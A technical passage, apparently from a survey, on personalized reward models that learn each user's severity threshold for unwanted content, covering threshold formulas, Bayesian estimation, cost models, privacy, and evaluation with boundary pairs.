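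People may also have given too few labels. With about 45 test comparisons per person, the margin of error for one person's accuracy is roughly plus or minus 14 points, so the study could detect only effects that were consistent across many people and could easily miss a personal preference that affects a few choices. Suppose one person in ten has a low threshold, 2% of that person's comparisons are boundary pairs, and the population direction gets half of those wrong. Even a perfect personal model would raise overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Collecting more boundary pairs would help more than collecting more labels of the same kind.

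The third possibility is that people have stable preferences that the model can't represent. Its reward changes at a constant rate along a direction, so it can't drop suddenly at a personal threshold. Each person's direction is also the same for every prompt, so the model may miss someone whose limits depend on the request. The planted preferences were all linear too, so recovering them doesn't show that the method would detect a threshold. The frozen representation may also have lost details that matter to some people, because it comes from a reward model trained to score responses the same way for everyone.

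Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only what this method can recover from these data, not that personal preferences are absent. Even so, the results mean that developers who say a reward model is personal should show that its accuracy falls when they remove the personal part or replace it with someone else's. This test is quick, as one fit to the 200 people took about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

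### Simulated and real people

The largest gains from personal reward models come from simulated people:

| Method and data | Whose preferences | Accuracy | Accuracy of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training, UF-P-2 | Simulated | 75.4% | 49.9%, one shared reward model |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 93.8% | 86.4%, one shared reward model |
| PAL, images with colour filters | Real choices plus simulated colour preferences | 95.2% | 75.4%, one shared reward model |
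| PAL, summaries | Real | 59.7%, five prototypes | 59.3%, one prototype |
| LoRe, summaries | Real | 66.5% | 63.7%, one shared reward model |
| Liu and colleagues' method, summaries | Real | 74.7% | 73.3%, best earlier method |
| EpiPersona, PRISM | Real | 60.2% | 56.6%, one shared reward model |

Simulated people are useful for checking whether a method works when personal preferences exist, but they don't show how common such preferences are, because the researchers chose them. In UF-P-2, for example, a shared reward model does no better than chance, so nearly all the predictable variation is personal.

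A simulation can also favour a particular method. PersonalLLM creates each person as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, with weights that add up to 1, which is the same formula LoRe uses. That test also compared each person's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so few pairs had similar scores.

Test-time training beat the strongest competing method by an average of 3.9 points across three benchmarks and two small language models. This is good evidence that it makes better use of past comparisons than putting them in the prompt does. But all three benchmarks use simulated people, so it is still unclear whether the method would find anything in PRISM or Community Alignment that Eldagla and colleagues' method missed.

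The gains on real people are smaller. In its test on summaries, PAL scored between 59.3% and 59.7% whether it used one, five or ten prototypes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the annotators followed a strict rubric and the dataset's creators kept only those who agreed with them often enough. Such data can't show much about personal preferences with any method. LoRe's gain on summaries is larger, but it is unclear whether the bug affected that result.

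EpiPersona has the strongest positive result on real people in the table. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, its lead over a shared reward model on PRISM was larger than the margins of error. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 1.4 points (58.5% against 57.1%) and the margins of error overlapped. EpiPersona also has a different architecture from the shared model, which may account for part of the gain. Testing it with another person's history would show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

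### When differences between people help

Differences between people can also make a shared model easier to learn. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies rewards of the form

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

The system has to learn features φ that are the same for everyone and weights λ_u for each person. Kang measures regret, the reward people lose when the system ranks the wrong response first.

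By the theorem, total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if people's weights cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change someone's best response. Otherwise, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for every method in a broad class. A simple way to meet the condition is to have people whose weights together cover all directions, which takes at least as many people as features.

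Suppose the features are gore and profanity, and everyone minds both equally. Their choices then depend only on the total, so the system can't learn how much of each a response contains. Adding one person who minds only gore lets the system separate the two.

This lesson matters most for newcomers, whom the theorem doesn't cover. In the example, confusing gore with profanity does no harm as long as everyone minds both equally, because their rewards depend only on the total of the two. The mistake becomes harmful when a newcomer minds only one of them.

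For the fixed group of people in the theorem, diversity may matter less than the paper suggests. Kang also assumes that each person's best response beats all others by a minimum margin. A mistake that changes nobody's choices leaves everyone's rewards in the same order, so it can't change anyone's best response. In a companion result for labels collected in advance, Kang shows that regret falls exponentially as labels accumulate. The formal statement of that result assumes the minimum margin and some technical conditions, but not diversity.

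The simulations support the positive half of the theorem. With ten simulated users and ten features, nearly all the regret came early and the total then levelled off. These users met the diversity condition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that condition fails.

Developers should therefore recruit people with different combinations of limits, including some who reject gore but accept profanity and some who do the reverse. A model trained on a thousand people who all reject both would learn very little about how to serve someone who rejects only one.

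## Building the threshold into the model

Better labels don't help a personal reward model whose formula can't represent a threshold. Most of the designs in the previous section have this problem to some degree, and a little algebra shows how closely each one can approximate a threshold.

### What the common formulas can represent

In the simplest case, severity s is one feature of a response, and each person u has their own weight on it:

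r_u = q + w_u × s + c_u

Here q is the quality that everyone values, and c_u is a personal constant, such as a general tendency to like things. The constant cancels when the person compares two responses, so it can't represent a threshold. The only personal term left is the weight w_u, which can favor either more severity or less, but not both. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 who enjoys vivid writing prefers a severity of 0.45 over 0.3, which requires a positive weight, and 0.3 over 0.7, which requires a negative one.

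In their work on travel choices, Cantillo and Ortúzar found that mixed logit, a model in which people's weights vary at random, could not represent thresholds. When people did have thresholds, models that left them out made serious errors in estimation and prediction.

The ideal points of Chen and colleagues do better, because liking can rise and then fall. With severity as the only dimension, an ideal point a_u and a scale c, the reward is

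−c(s − a_u)² = −cs² + 2c × a_u × s − c × a_u²

The last term is a personal constant and cancels. The only personal part left is again a weight on severity, and the turning point comes from the term −cs², which is the same for everyone. With a_u at 0.38 and c at 57, this formula gives the right probabilities for both comparisons above. But although the curve turns where it should, it doesn't drop sharply at the threshold, so the formula predicts that the person picks severity 0.49 over 0.51 only 57% of the time, when the true figure is 99.6%.

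A basis reward can be any function of the text, so it can include a sharp drop. The running example needs only two basis rewards, one that drops at 0.5 and one that drops at 0.9. These cannot represent a newcomer whose threshold is 0.7, because the method of Bose and colleagues requires the newcomer's reward to be a weighted average of the two. If each drop is a penalty of 5, an equal mix gives a penalty of 2.5 between 0.5 and 0.9 and a penalty of 5 above 0.9, with no drop at 0.7.

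A table with n people as rows and n severity levels as columns shows the general problem. Each entry is 1 if the person accepts that level and 0 if they reject it. The first person accepts only the mildest level, the second accepts the two mildest, and so on. Each row has a 1 in a column where all the rows above it have 0, so no row is a linear combination of earlier ones. The table therefore has full rank, and reproducing it exactly requires at least n basis rewards.

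A few components nevertheless capture most of the table's squared size, the sum of its squared entries. As the table grows, the best single component captures about 81%, the best two capture 90% and the best five capture 96%. Here is what these approximations give for the person whose threshold is 0.5:

| Severity | True acceptance | One component | Two components | Five components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
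| 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

With five components, the largest errors are near the threshold. If crossing it lowers the person's reward by 5 units, they pick 0.45 over 0.55 about 99% of the time, but the five-component model predicts 92% and the two-component model predicts 73%. A developer who looks only at the average error would see a good fit.

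A flexible network that receives a user embedding avoids these limits in principle, because one number in the embedding could act as the threshold. But the network would have to learn this from the data, and ordinary preference data contain few boundary pairs.

### An explicit threshold

Developers can instead write the threshold into the formula. As an illustration, take

r = q − M × σ(k × (s − t))

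Here t is the personal threshold, M is the penalty for crossing it, and k is the steepness of the drop. With k at 20, the penalty climbs from 10% to 90% of M over a severity range of 0.22. The person has to choose between a response with severity 0.3 and a better-written one with severity 0.7 whose quality is higher by 1. With M at 5 and t at 0.5, the calculation is:

| | Quality | Penalty | Reward |
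|---|---|---|---|
| First response, severity 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Second response, severity 0.7 | 1 | 4.91 | −3.91 |

The gap is 3.82, so the person chooses the second response about 2% of the time. For someone with a threshold of 0.9, the same formula gives 71%. The threshold t doesn't cancel as a personal constant would, because it determines which of the two responses receives the penalty. As before, we learn little about t from a choice unless the two responses form a boundary pair.

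For the person with a threshold of 0.5, the second response would need a quality advantage of about 4.8 to win half the time.

Learning t can be difficult because q usually comes from a network that reads the whole text, including its severity. The network can build the average person's penalty into q, which leaves t to explain only how people differ. If everyone had the same threshold, the comparisons could not separate this penalty from q at all. Acceptability labels help because they give direct evidence about t.

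#### Why training can get stuck

Reward models normally learn by gradient descent, which changes each number in the direction that lowers the loss. For t, this works only if a small change in t alters some response's reward. The table shows how much the reward changes per unit of t, with M at 5:

| Steepness k | Response at the threshold | Response 0.2 away | Response 0.4 away |
|---|---|---|---|
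| 5 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 125 | 0.000001 | practically 0 |

Suppose k = 100 and the initial guess for the threshold, t, is 0.9 for someone whose real threshold is 0.5. The model treats severities 0.3 and 0.7 as equally acceptable and, if their quality is equal, predicts a 50% chance of the person choosing each. The person always picks the milder one, so the prediction is badly wrong. But a small change in t has almost no effect on the prediction, so training leaves t at 0.9.

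One remedy is to increase the steepness k gradually. Developers start with k at about 5, so that responses far from the threshold still affect the estimate of t, and raise k as the estimates settle. Another remedy is to estimate t without gradients, by calculating how well each threshold in a grid of candidates explains the person's answers.

#### A Bayesian update

A grid also lets us calculate how uncertain the threshold is. Suppose there are ten severity levels, and a person may accept none of them, only the mildest, and so on up to all ten. The threshold then has eleven possible positions, which we first treat as equally likely. Suppose also that the person accepts level 5 and rejects level 8, and that 5% of answers are errors.

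| Number of levels the person accepts | Probability of both answers, for each position | Updated probability of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 7.7% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 87.7% |
| 8, 9 or 10 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 4.6% |

Two labels therefore put 88% of the probability on a threshold between levels 5 and 8. If the person then accepts level 6, the chance that they accept exactly six or seven levels is 90%.

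Developers can improve on equal starting probabilities if they know how thresholds are distributed in the population. In the running example, 70% of people accept nine of the ten levels and 30% accept five. With these shares as the starting probabilities, the same two labels give an 89% chance that this person accepts exactly five levels.

However, using data about the population makes a model slower to recognize unusual people. If only 1% of people reject level 5, someone who rejects it once has a 16% chance of being one of them, because an error is the more likely explanation. A second, independent rejection raises this to 78%, and a third to 99%. If the starting probability is zero, no number of rejections will change it, so developers should leave some probability on every position, including those that nobody in the training data occupied.

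### Choice models with cutoffs

Researchers in marketing and transport have fitted models of this kind for decades. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, set the probability of choosing an option to zero if it fails the person's screen. They handled the discontinuity with Bayesian data augmentation, which repeatedly draws plausible values for unobserved quantities. In a study of camera choices, they estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute. Terui and Dahana (2006), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Price Thresholds*, used related methods to estimate each shopper's own price thresholds.

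A model that screens options before comparing them needs a lot of computation when there are many, because m options allow 2^m − 1 different sets of survivors. Reward modelling is an easy case, since two responses allow only three sets. Most transport researchers have avoided the problem by including a penalty in an option's value. In Swait's *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, the penalty starts at the cutoff and grows linearly. Martínez, Aguila and Hurtubia argue in *The Constrained Multinomial Logit* that the kink at the cutoff makes some calculations difficult. They instead multiply an option's weight in the choice by a logistic factor that falls from 1 towards 0 around the person's cutoff, which is equivalent to adding the factor's logarithm to the option's value.

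These penalties have different shapes beyond the threshold. For a threshold of 0.5 and comparable settings, they are:

| Model | Severity 0.3 | Severity 0.7 | Severity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative formula, M = 5, k = 20 | 0.09 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Martínez and colleagues, steepness 20 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Swait, slope 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Screening | 0 | infinite | infinite |

(Martínez and colleagues describe their penalty as growing exponentially outside the limits, but their formula makes it grow almost linearly.)

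Developers can test which shape is more accurate by having a person compare a few pairs of responses beyond their threshold. Given two equally well-written responses at 0.7 and 0.9, both unacceptable, the illustrative formula predicts that the person picks the milder one 52% of the time, while the formula of Martínez and colleagues predicts 98%. The result affects what a language model should do when every option is bad.

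Like Truong and colleagues' work, *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (Dubey, Cats and colleagues, 2021) estimates cutoffs from people's choices instead of asking for them. This requires choices that reveal the cutoffs. Martínez and colleagues point out that people seldom choose anything near or beyond their limits, so everyday behaviour contains little evidence of where those limits are. They recommend surveys with options close to the cutoff, which for a reward model means boundary pairs.

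#### Gated reward models

The most similar reward models for text are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sets the weight of each of several reward functions. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained such a model with extra terms that favoured using few experts at a time and keeping them different from one another. The experts specialised in recognisable subjects, such as cooking or fiction. Adjusting the router on 50 examples of a new preference raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same architecture trained without the extra terms. In a separate test, the specialised model was 2.7 points less accurate overall than the ordinary mixture.

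This router's only input is the prompt. It can switch experts when the subject changes from cooking to fiction, but not when a story becomes too graphic. Adding the response's severity and the reader's identity to its inputs would be a small change that turns the design into a threshold model. The illustrative formula is itself a mixture of two experts, one giving q and the other q − M, with σ(k × (s − t)) as the weight on the second.

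### A separate cost model

Some developers keep unacceptability out of the reward altogether. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Crowdworkers said which of two responses was more harmful and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. The loss for the cost C is

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(v₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(v₂ × C(less harmful))

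Here v₁ and v₂ are +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies on the border and has a cost of zero. This imaginary response supplies a fixed point that comparisons between real responses can't provide.

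Across three rounds of training, the cost model's sign matched the safety label 85% to 96% of the time, and the model ranked pairs correctly 74% to 76% of the time. The sign accuracy is a weak measure of how precisely the model locates the border, since responses far from it are easy to classify. Both kinds of label were useful. When the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less effectively.

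The language model then maximises reward while keeping cost down. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero but found this hard to guarantee, so they constrained the average instead. Training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

where d is a safety margin. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is too high and falls once it is low enough. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two aims as well. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had dropped from 53% to 2.5%.

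#### When the limit is personal

Dai and colleagues' border represents one general standard, under which a response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. A border learned from pooled personal verdicts would be wrong for the minority. If seven people call B acceptable and three don't, safety labels alone give B a cost of ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85, so the model classes it as acceptable for everyone.

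The obvious fix is to give each person their own zero point, for example with C_u = k × (s − t_u). The safety-label part of the loss then becomes the Rasch model described earlier.

Limiting an average can also fail to enforce a person's threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets the limit as an average cost of at most d. If the cost is severity and d is a person's threshold of 0.5, a language model that writes A (severity 0.3) half the time and B (severity 0.7) half the time meets the limit exactly, although the person rejects half of the responses. This can happen because, for any given λ, the model maximises q − λs, the same linear weighting of severity that could not represent a threshold earlier. Developers can avoid this by making the cost a step, 1 for a response beyond the person's threshold and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of unacceptable responses, and d can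 be set close to zero.

Averaging across people also hides violations. If everyone in the running example gets B, severity is 0.2 below the threshold for seven people and 0.2 above it for three. The average excess is −0.08, so the constraint on the average is met even though three people receive something they always reject. Enforcing personal limits requires a separate constraint, and in effect a separate multiplier, for each person.

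Retraining a language model for every user is impractical, so developers would probably apply personal limits when the model writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and weighs reward against a penalty during generation, and it could in principle accept a different limit for each user. A simpler method is a filter that generates eight responses, discards those beyond the person's threshold and returns the best of the rest. This gives the threshold absolute priority with no penalty to tune, as far as the severity scores are right. If each response has a 30% chance of being acceptable, all eight fail about 6% of the time, and the system must then try again or say that it can't help.

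#### A recommender with personal sensitivities

In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a related system that recommends films and games in conversation. It scores each film's risk for 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore or a history of self-harm. GPT-5.2, which had no mechanism for respecting these sensitivities, violated them in 35% of its top five film recommendations. A trained eight-billion-parameter model violated them in 1.2%, but its top ten included somewhat fewer of the films that people had actually suggested (11.1% against 13.8%).

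The system was trained on the same risk scores later used to evaluate it, so the low figure partly shows that it learned the scoring rule. Human raters also found violations in fewer than 0.5% of recommendations from two versions of the system, but they didn't rate a competitor for comparison. In a check of 50 test cases, annotators said the reference recommendations respected the stated sensitivity only 74% of the time, so the database's thresholds evidently differed from the annotators'.

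Its training method addresses a problem from the discussion of large penalties, which can obscure differences in quality when an algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation. Hao and colleagues normalise relevance and safety separately before adding them. This removes the effect of the penalty's size, so the weights on the two parts decide the balance. Equal weights can give safety too little influence. If developers normalise within a group of eight responses, and the only unacceptable response is also the only good one, its advantage in quality exactly cancels its penalty, and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

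### Who decides what is severe

Every model in this section needs a severity score, which reflects someone's judgment of what is severe. Hao and colleagues took their scores from three sources. IMDb's Parent Guide grades films from "none" to "severe" on five qualities, the website DoesTheDogDie collects its users' warnings about specific content, and the Entertainment Software Rating Board rates games by age. The first and third exist largely to tell parents what suits children, which may not match what disturbs an adult.

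A personal threshold can correct for some disagreement with the database's severity scores. If someone finds everything 0.1 more severe than its score, lowering their threshold by 0.1 fixes the problem. Lowering the threshold doesn't help a reader who finds a reference to lynching extreme when its score is mild, but who agrees with all the other scores. A threshold low enough to exclude the reference would also exclude a great deal they enjoy, so they need a different severity score for that subject.

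Sensitivities in SafeCRS are personal, but every user has the same cutoff of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly "moderate". A user who can bear moderate gore but not severe gore cannot express this.

#### Several qualities at once

When a model covers several sensitive qualities, its builder has to decide how to combine them. SafeCRS takes a weighted average of a film's grades. If a sensitivity weights violence and frightening scenes equally, a film with severe violence and no frightening scenes scores 0.5 and passes. SafeCRS partly makes up for this with specific warnings, such as animal death, that set the risk to its maximum regardless of the average.

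Adding up the penalties has the opposite fault. With the illustrative formula, a response 0.05 below the person's threshold on each of four qualities gets a penalty of about 1.3 for each. The total, about 5.4 before rounding, is more than the penalty for going far beyond a single limit, even though the response crosses none. Using only the largest penalty gives about 1.3. Martínez and colleagues, whose model adds penalties, consider it plausible that limits a person hasn't reached still have some influence.

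Attributes may also interact, for example if someone accepts gore in a serious war story but not in a joke. Dubey and colleagues use a function called the Choquet integral, which gives every combination of attributes its own weight. The number of combinations doubles with each added attribute. Four attributes have 16 combinations, two of which have fixed weights, and few people give enough labels to estimate each of the other 14.

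#### Thresholds that move with the request

A threshold that depends on the request could be written as t_u + b, where t_u is the person's usual threshold and b is a shift that everyone shares for that kind of request. If b is 0.3 for questions about wound care and −0.4 for bedtime stories, someone with a usual threshold of 0.5 accepts severities up to 0.8 for wound care and 0.1 for bedtime stories. With four qualities, each person then needs four numbers instead of one for every combination of quality and kind of request. Cantillo and Ortúzar similarly let their thresholds depend on the person's characteristics and the conditions of the choice. A shared shift fails for people whom the context affects differently, such as a nurse who wants full detail at work and none at home.

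The request may also involve more than one person. In an example from Hao and colleagues, a user wants a film for an eight-year-old girl and adds, "I have a severe phobia of firearms". Hao and colleagues treat this as a child's fear, but the user is describing their own phobia. If the user and the girl plan to watch together, the system has to respect both people's limits.

#### Unequal costs of error

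The model's estimate of a threshold will never be exact, and an error in one direction can do more harm than an error in the other. In the running example, someone who accepts B gains 0.4 if they get it instead of A, and someone who rejects it loses 5.3. The system should therefore write B only if the chance that the person accepts it is above 5.3 / 5.7, or 93%. If people who reject B valued it at −0.1 instead of −5, the cutoff would be 50%. After the two labels in the Bayesian example, the chance that the person accepts level 7 is 34%, which is below both cutoffs, so the system should write the milder response.

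Constraints need the same caution. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, explain that the objective being maximised only has to rank responses correctly, whereas a constraint depends on the estimated values themselves. An error that doesn't change the ranking can therefore still cause a constraint to be violated. They apply the constraints to a deliberately low estimate of the model's performance on each secondary aim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains under a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then tests whether the finished model meets the actual limit with high confidence. Both methods constrain an average over many prompts. When a new user has given only a few labels, a pessimistic estimate of their threshold may be far below the true one, so they would get bland responses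 until the system has learned more about them.

#### Privacy

A person's sharp limit on depictions of self-harm or sexual assault may point to something that happened to them, and limits on other subjects may point to their religion. SafeCRS infers such sensitivities from what people say or imply in conversation. It also learns to write a short explanation before each answer that names the sensitivity it detected and lists the films it removed with their risk scores, and anyone with access to the logs can read this explanation.

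Asking people to set their own limits reveals less about them than guessing the reasons for those limits. A system can keep needles off screen without knowing why someone wants to avoid them. Developers can also store thresholds on the user's device, keep them coarse, and let people see, correct and delete them. Users' corrections matter for accuracy too, because annotators judged about 7% of the inferred sensitivities in SafeCRS to be a poor fit for the user.

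#### Limits that should not be personal

Personal thresholds suit content that mainly affects the person who reads it. Instructions for poisoning someone are dangerous because they can be used to harm another person, and the reader's tolerance doesn't change that.

*Palette* (2026) formalises the distinction with two sets of requests, those that general safety rules permit and those that are legitimate for a particular user. A request in both sets is safe, and a request in neither is a universal harm. A request that only the general rules permit violates a personal constraint, and the system should decline it for this user. A request that is legitimate only for this user, perhaps because of their profession, breaks the general rules but may be allowed.

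By this definition, a request stops being a universal harm as soon as someone adds it to a user's legitimate set, however dangerous it is. The scheme therefore depends on who controls that set. Users can safely remove things they don't want to see, but someone else must authorise adding anything that the general rules forbid.

For severity, this suggests using whichever is lower, the person's threshold or a ceiling that the developers set for everyone. The ceiling can vary with the request and can be high for fiction. A minimum may also be necessary. Someone who dislikes medical bluntness can reasonably ask for gentler wording, but a system that hid the warning signs of a heart attack to respect that preference would endanger them.

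## Testing a reward model for flattened minority boundaries

Suppose developers test a reward model on 100 people, with 100 pairs of responses for each. Ten people have a stricter threshold than the rest, and it decides their choice in 8 pairs each. A reward model that ignores the stricter threshold gets all 80 of those pairs wrong, but its accuracy over the 10,000 pairs falls by only 0.8 percentage points.

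Developers can easily miss a loss of that size. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error on 10,000 pairs is slightly more than 0.8 points. They may prefer the faulty model, because a gain of one point on the other 9,920 pairs adds 99 correct answers, which outnumber the 80 wrong ones.

Calculating accuracy person by person helps only a little. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains personal reward models with extra weight on people whose preferences are hard to learn, calculates each person's accuracy and reports the average. Everyone in the example has the same number of pairs, so that average also falls by 0.8 points. Each of the ten people loses 8 points, but that is within the margin of error for one person's 100 pairs, which is about 8.5 points. The fault becomes obvious only when developers score the boundary pairs separately.

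### Building the ladders

The test needs several severity ladders for each quality and kind of request. A language model can write the versions, but people have to check their order. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and asked 100 people to rate 150 of these versions. The intended level of harm correlated with the ratings at 0.59. Part of the mismatch may come from differences between subjects, but the correlation is too low for developers to assume that neighbouring steps are in the right order.

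If the more graphic versions on a ladder are also longer, a reward model that scores longer responses lower will seem to have learned the threshold. Developers can borrow two checks from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The first trains simple classifiers to tell preferred from rejected responses by style alone, using either common function words or features such as sentence length and punctuation. The second uses a language model to paraphrase every response, which in the paper changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

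The style classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so style carried some information about the correct answer. Ma and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that style offers no reliable shortcut. If a similar classifier can guess a response's position on a severity ladder, developers should rewrite the ladder.

Each person then says which responses are acceptable to them, judging some responses twice. The repeated judgments show the highest accuracy any model could reach. If someone changes 15% of their answers near the threshold because of independent slips, a perfect model would match only about 92% of their labels there. As with the HateXplain classifiers, low accuracy on difficult items does not by itself show that the model is at fault.

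Developers should also reserve whole ladders for testing. If a person's verdict on level 6 of a story is in the training data and level 7 of the same story is in the test, the reward model may do well just by recognising the story.

### Scoring the boundary

The basic measure is boundary accuracy, the share of a person's boundary pairs in which the reward model scores the acceptable response higher. On its own, this measure rewards excessive caution. In the running example, three people have a threshold of 0.5. On a ladder with severities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each of them accepts five responses and rejects five, which makes 25 boundary pairs. In another ten pairs, both responses are acceptable and the person prefers the more vivid one.

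| What the reward model has learned | Boundary pairs right | Acceptable pairs right | Halfway point of the drop | Width of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's threshold of 0.9 | 5 of 25 | 10 of 10 | 0.9 | under 0.1 |
| A threshold of 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | under 0.1 |
| Milder is always better | 25 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| A straight slope from 0.3 to 0.7 | 25 of 25 | 3 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
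| The person's own threshold | 25 of 25 | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | under 0.1 |

The halfway point is the severity at which the reward has fallen halfway from its highest value to its lowest. The location error is the halfway point minus the person's threshold, and it is +0.4 when the halfway point is at the majority's threshold. A positive error means the model is too permissive for this person. The width is the range of severity over which the reward goes from 10% to 90% of the way through its fall. Developers need both numbers because a model that simply prefers mild responses has its halfway point at 0.5 by coincidence.

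Boundary pairs also need sorting by distance. A model with a threshold of 0.6 gets 80% of this person's boundary pairs right but fails every pair that contains the response at 0.55. Pairs whose responses lie far apart test whether the model has learned a threshold at all, and pairs close to the threshold test whether the learned threshold is in the right place.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that reward models can score equally good answers very differently, so every level of the ladder should have several paraphrases. A drop in score counts as real only if it is large compared with the spread among paraphrases of the same severity. If the system uses the score as a filter, developers also have to test the cutoff. They can count how many acceptable responses it blocks for each person and how many unacceptable ones it lets through.

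#### Swapping in another person's model

To test a personal reward model, developers should score each person's pairs again with the model of another person chosen at random. Eldagla and colleagues' personal directions failed this check on real data. Suppose all ten people in the running example have perfect personal models. For one of the three with the lower threshold, the swap reduces boundary accuracy from 100% to 38% on average, because seven of the nine other models have the majority's threshold. For someone in the majority, accuracy falls only to 93%, counting ties as half right. An average over everyone would therefore understate how much the personal part matters for the three.

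The test also needs a shared reward model as a baseline. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) compared seven personalized reward models on PRISM. The best predicted 74.3% of choices, while an ordinary shared model predicted 77.9%.

### How much the results can vary

If a reward model gets half of 80 boundary pairs right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, provided the pairs are independent. They rarely are. A model that misplaces one person's threshold will probably get many of that person's pairs wrong together. With m pairs per person and a correlation of ρ between results from the same person, n pairs carry as much information as

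n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent pairs. For ten people with eight pairs each, this gives:

| Correlation within a person | Equivalent independent pairs | Margin of error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | ±11 points |
| 0.3 | 26 | ±19 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 points |

Adding people reduces the margin much more than adding pairs per person. With a correlation of 0.3, doubling the pairs per person reduces the margin from 19 points to 18, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 14. These formulas are rough for so few people, so it is better to resample people many times, keeping each person's pairs together, and see how much the result changes.

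If one person in ten has a strict threshold, finding 40 such people means recruiting about 400. A short ladder of four labels can screen everyone with little effort. It will also select some people who only made a labeling mistake, so the thresholds for everyone selected should be estimated from new labels.

#### The worst-served people

Developers should report the average boundary accuracy, the share of people for whom it is below 50%, and the average for the worst-served tenth of people. The lowest individual score is a poor guide by itself. If a model's true accuracy is 75% for each of 100 people, and each person has eight boundary pairs, luck alone will give at least one person a score of three out of eight or lower 94% of the time. To avoid mistaking bad luck for low accuracy, developers can use half of each person's pairs to identify the worst-served people and the other half to measure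 the model's accuracy for them.

### Why demographic averages are not enough

Many evaluations compare groups, such as men with women or one country with another. Suppose the 100 people from the start of this section belong to two groups of 50, with five strict people in each. A model that ignores the strict threshold does equally well in both groups, so the comparison shows no gap. Even if all ten strict people belonged to the same group, the gap would be only 1.6 points. Applying the strict threshold to that whole group would then be wrong for 40 of its 50 members.

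In PluriHarms, a person's demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between requests, which limits how much any trait could explain. Still, GPT-4.1 predicted 50 of a person's ratings more accurately when given their other 100 ratings than when given the crowd's average ratings, with average errors of 19.6 and 25.4 points on the 100-point scale. Some of that improvement may come from learning that a person tends to give high numbers, which isn't evidence of a threshold.

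### Checking the language model itself

A reward model can pass all these tests and still steer a language model badly. Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds a personal reward at each step of writing. The system considers the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

log(language model's probability) + λ × personal reward

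Here λ sets the influence of the reward. The researchers then measured policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score ranks a person's preferred response above the rejected one. These are some of their results on summaries of Reddit posts:

| Reward model | Accuracy by itself | Policy accuracy with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|
| A small network for each person | 76.8% | 55.1% |
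| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| None | not applicable | 64.6% |

The more accurate of these two reward models gave the worse result, and both did worse than the language model alone. Across all the methods tested, accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the results. Thresholds add another difficulty, because a half-written story may not show how graphic its ending will be, so a reward for partial text may come too late.

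Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. In another test, Rezk and colleagues had the system write titles for research papers and compared them with the papers' real titles. Reward models that differed by 20 points in accuracy led to titles of almost the same quality.

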